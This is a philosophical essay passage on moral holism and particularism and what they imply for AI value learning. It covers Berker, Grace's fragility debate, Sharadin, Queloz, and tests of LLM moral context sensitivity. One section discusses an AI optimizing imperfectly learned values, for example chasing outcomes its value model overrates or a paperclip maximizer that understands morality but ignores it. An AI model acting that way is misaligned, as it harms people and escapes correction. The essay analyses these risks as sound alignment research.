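Particularists like Dancy accept both holism and the claim that no finite formula captures how the reasons in a situation combine to make an act right or wrong. Berker argues that the two claims together leave them without a coherent notion of a reason. He compares their view to a physics in which the force one particle exerts on another depends on all the other particles in a way no formula can capture. The total force on a particle is sometimes the sum of the individual forces and sometimes something else, and no formula determines which. In such a physics, it would be hard to say what an individual force was.

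Berker finds that particularists can't use several definitions of a reason. They can't define a reason for an act as something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant, because holism allows a feature to count differently when the other features are absent. Nor can they define it as something whose removal would make the act less right, since removing one feature can change what the others contribute.

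A third definition is that a reason in favour pushes the verdict towards the act being right. This works when we add the weights of the reasons, but not under every formula for combining them. In one of Berker's examples, the total is the product of two weights. Weights of +3 and +2 give +6, but so do −3 and −2, so two reasons against an act support it as strongly as two reasons in favour. Particularists who think no formula exists have trouble ruling out such results.

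Particularists could accept a formula for combining reasons, but then they would have to accept some moral principles. Berker thinks they might do better to drop the idea that individual reasons determine what is right. The argument has critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Lechler (2012) for discussion.

Berker's objection doesn't apply to everyone who thinks that context matters, because context makes value hard to write down only if the effects of context follow no short pattern. Happiness × novelty has only two variables and a multiplication sign. Happiness × (novelty − 1), under which happiness can change valence, is barely longer.

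### Learned values and learned faces

Designers may not have to write values down, since an agent can learn them from examples. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubted that small errors in learned values would be ruinous. She pointed out that the usual examples of fragility involve a person who tries to describe what is valuable and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. A system that has learned from many pictures of faces also gets faces slightly wrong, but what it produces will usually look like a face. Grace added that even a written description might come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

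If she is right, a learner might pick up conditions as well as dimensions. Nobody has to tell it that malicious pleasure is an exception if the examples show this. But the examples must separate malice from the things that usually accompany it. Suppose people label cases as good or bad, and every cruel person in those cases really hurts someone. Two theories then fit all the labels:

| Case | Theory A: all pleasure is good, but pain matters more | Theory B: pain is bad, and so is pleasure at someone's supposed pain |
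|---|---|---|
| A concert | Good | Good |
| A painful accident | Bad | Bad |
| Real cruelty | Bad | Bad |
| Staged cruelty | Good | Bad |

Without labeled examples like the one in the last row, the learner has no reason to prefer Theory B, however many concerts the data includes. Adding a few cases of staged cruelty would help.

Grace's post led to a debate that continued for several years. Some critics replied that recognizing typical faces is much easier for a system than staying accurate when someone searches for the image it scores highest. That image may be meaningless noise, and an agent that reshaped the world to score as highly as possible on its learned values might produce something similar. Defenders of Grace answered that systems trained to generate faces don't leave out important features, and that such noise may turn up only when somebody looks for it. Which comparison is better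 depends on whether the agent aims for outcomes that resemble good examples or for the highest score it can find.

Another reply was that understanding a value is different from having it. A paperclip maximizer could predict our moral judgements perfectly and carry on making paperclips. In response, someone suggested using a learned model of human judgement as the agent's objective, so that the agent would pursue the values the model had learned. But the agent would then search for outcomes that the model rates highly, including any that it rates highly by mistake, which brings back the problem of the noisy image.

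Grace also thought that much depends on whether people can correct an AI's values before it controls most decisions. She noted that companies and political processes already have goals that differ from ours, and that laws and social pressure restrain them. This is a good reason not to infer disaster directly from fragility, but it doesn't show that value isn't fragile, because RUIN is about what happens if an agent does optimize the world for incomplete values.

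Developments since then have helped Grace's case on understanding. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, cites a study in which people judged advice from the language model GPT-4o more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The later results on catastrophic proxies somewhat support her critics, though they don't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

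### Teaching morality before everything else

Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, criticizes the strategy of developing AI systems that can represent and respond to moral values before developing systems that can do the same for other values. This strategy may leave important examples out of what a system is taught. Sharadin finds it among developers who write down moral rules, train systems on labelled examples, or use human feedback. With human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the best-known work of this kind, developers try to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and all three traits are arguably moral virtues.

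Sharadin's main complaint is that developers have little reason to begin with morality, or with truthfulness or any other single kind of value. Humour and musical taste are valuable too, but Sharadin knew of nobody working on aligning a model's sense of humour. As an illustration, Sharadin compares this gap to image classifiers that were bad at identifying black faces, partly because their training data wasn't diverse enough.

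Sharadin also makes the stronger claim that if a particular philosophical view about value is true, teaching a system moral values first distorts what it learns, and ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to detecting the distortion.

Holism is one way this could happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Suppose a system first learns that offensiveness is bad, and its developers later add points for humour. A remark with 9 points for humour and −4 for offensiveness scores +5, so the system makes it. If offensiveness disables the value of humour, the correct score is −4. The system would have passed a test that covered only offensiveness.

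If an atomist is right that humour and offensiveness each make a fixed contribution, developers can teach them in either order and add the results. If a holist is right, they have to include examples in which the two occur together. The more the worth of one thing depends on others, the less developers can learn from testing each value separately.

### Inferring values that are missing from the data

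Even a varied set of examples has gaps, and an AI system might fill some of them by reasoning. Queloz discusses a hopeful remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could use the truths it already has to find missing ones and correct mistakes.

Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single *x*. We know the *x* isn't in the first or third row, so it is in the second. We also know it isn't where the second row meets the third column. It therefore isn't in the third column, even if nobody has told us that.

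Values may not fit together like this. Queloz draws on a form of pluralism on which values often conflict and we have no common unit for comparing them. If someone believes that Paris is both east and west of Prague, at least one of those beliefs is false. But if honesty is a reason against a white lie and kindness is a reason for it, both values may be real, and the person choosing may reasonably regret either choice. Removing the conflict from a model's training data would then make the data less accurate. Queloz concludes that if pluralists are right, it will be harder for models to go beyond their training data about values than about geography.

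As the endless loop shows, the statement that happiness, friendship and beauty are good doesn't imply that novelty is good too. A model that had learned about every value except novelty couldn't deduce the missing one the way we deduced the position of the *x*. This gap is unlikely, because people often complain about boredom. The greater danger is a value or condition that people rarely mention because nothing has threatened it so far.

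Queloz's argument doesn't depend on holism. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought there were several basic duties, such as keeping promises and improving oneself. As Berker interprets him, each of these always counts in the same direction, but no general rule fixes how much it weighs against the others. That view is atomistic about valence, yet a model following it would face conflicts it couldn't resolve by deduction. By contrast, McKeever and Ridge's sample theory is holistic, but anyone who knows its three sentences can work out the value of a pleasure they have never come across. Regularity helps a model fill gaps, and neither holism nor atomism settles how much regularity there is.

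Queloz also discusses Kaleido, a model by Sorensen and colleagues (2024) that represents conflicts between values explicitly. Given a description such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", it generates a hundred considerations and removes the irrelevant or repetitive ones. It gives each remaining one a relevance score between 0 and 1 and a valence of support, oppose, or either depending on context.

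The training data has about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. GPT-4 generated those examples, so a relevance score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 would be to mention a consideration. Queloz thinks such a model can usefully remind people of things they have overlooked, but it can't deduce values that GPT-4 left out. It also can't decide for someone how important each consideration is to them. Berker's argument also suggests that a label such as "oppose" is informative only if there is some regularity in how considerations behave or combine.

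### Testing whether models respond to context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 language models respond when the context of a moral dilemma changes. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One explicitly states the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and a third replaces strangers with people close to the decision maker, such as family.

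The researchers asked each model about each version 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. In the altered versions, nearly all of them chose to break it more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the benefits had the largest effect. Models that kept strictly to the rules in the original dilemmas changed their answers about as much as the others.

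A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found a different pattern. People's answers shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but the correlations between its shifts and theirs ranged from only 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. A smaller model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts correlated more strongly with theirs for explicit benefits (0.52) and vivid suffering (0.61). With only 20 dilemmas these correlations are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that gives the right answer in a standard case will also adjust correctly when the case changes.

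Sauter and Schirmer measured how far judgements shift, not whether a model detects that a reason has disappeared or reversed. A model might become more willing to kill the gang's leader because family ties strengthen the reason to save the hostages, or because loyalty to family is a further reason. An atomist can accept either explanation. The human answers also don't show which shifts are correct, since people may be wrong to care so much more about their own families.

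A test for disablers would need four versions of each case. Take Anna's promise to help Ben move house, and suppose a model recommends helping at these made-up rates:

| | No promise | Promise | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Ben threatened Anna | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Here the threats disable the promise, as Dancy says they should. If the last row went from 30% to 50%, the threats would only weaken the promise, and if it went from 30% to 10%, they would reverse it. Comparing only the two versions with a promise wouldn't show how the threats affect the promise. A fall from 80% to 50% could mean that the threats weakened it, or that it still added 40 points and the threats were a separate reason not to help.

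Dancy would have a reservation even about the four-way test, because removing one feature can introduce another. In an example Berker quotes, someone does a good deed partly because it is for a friend. If the recipient weren't a friend, the deed might be even better, since it would be for a stranger. Comparing the two cases would wrongly suggest that friendship counted against the deed. A tester could reduce this risk by also asking the model which facts count in favour of the act and checking whether its answers fit its recommendations.
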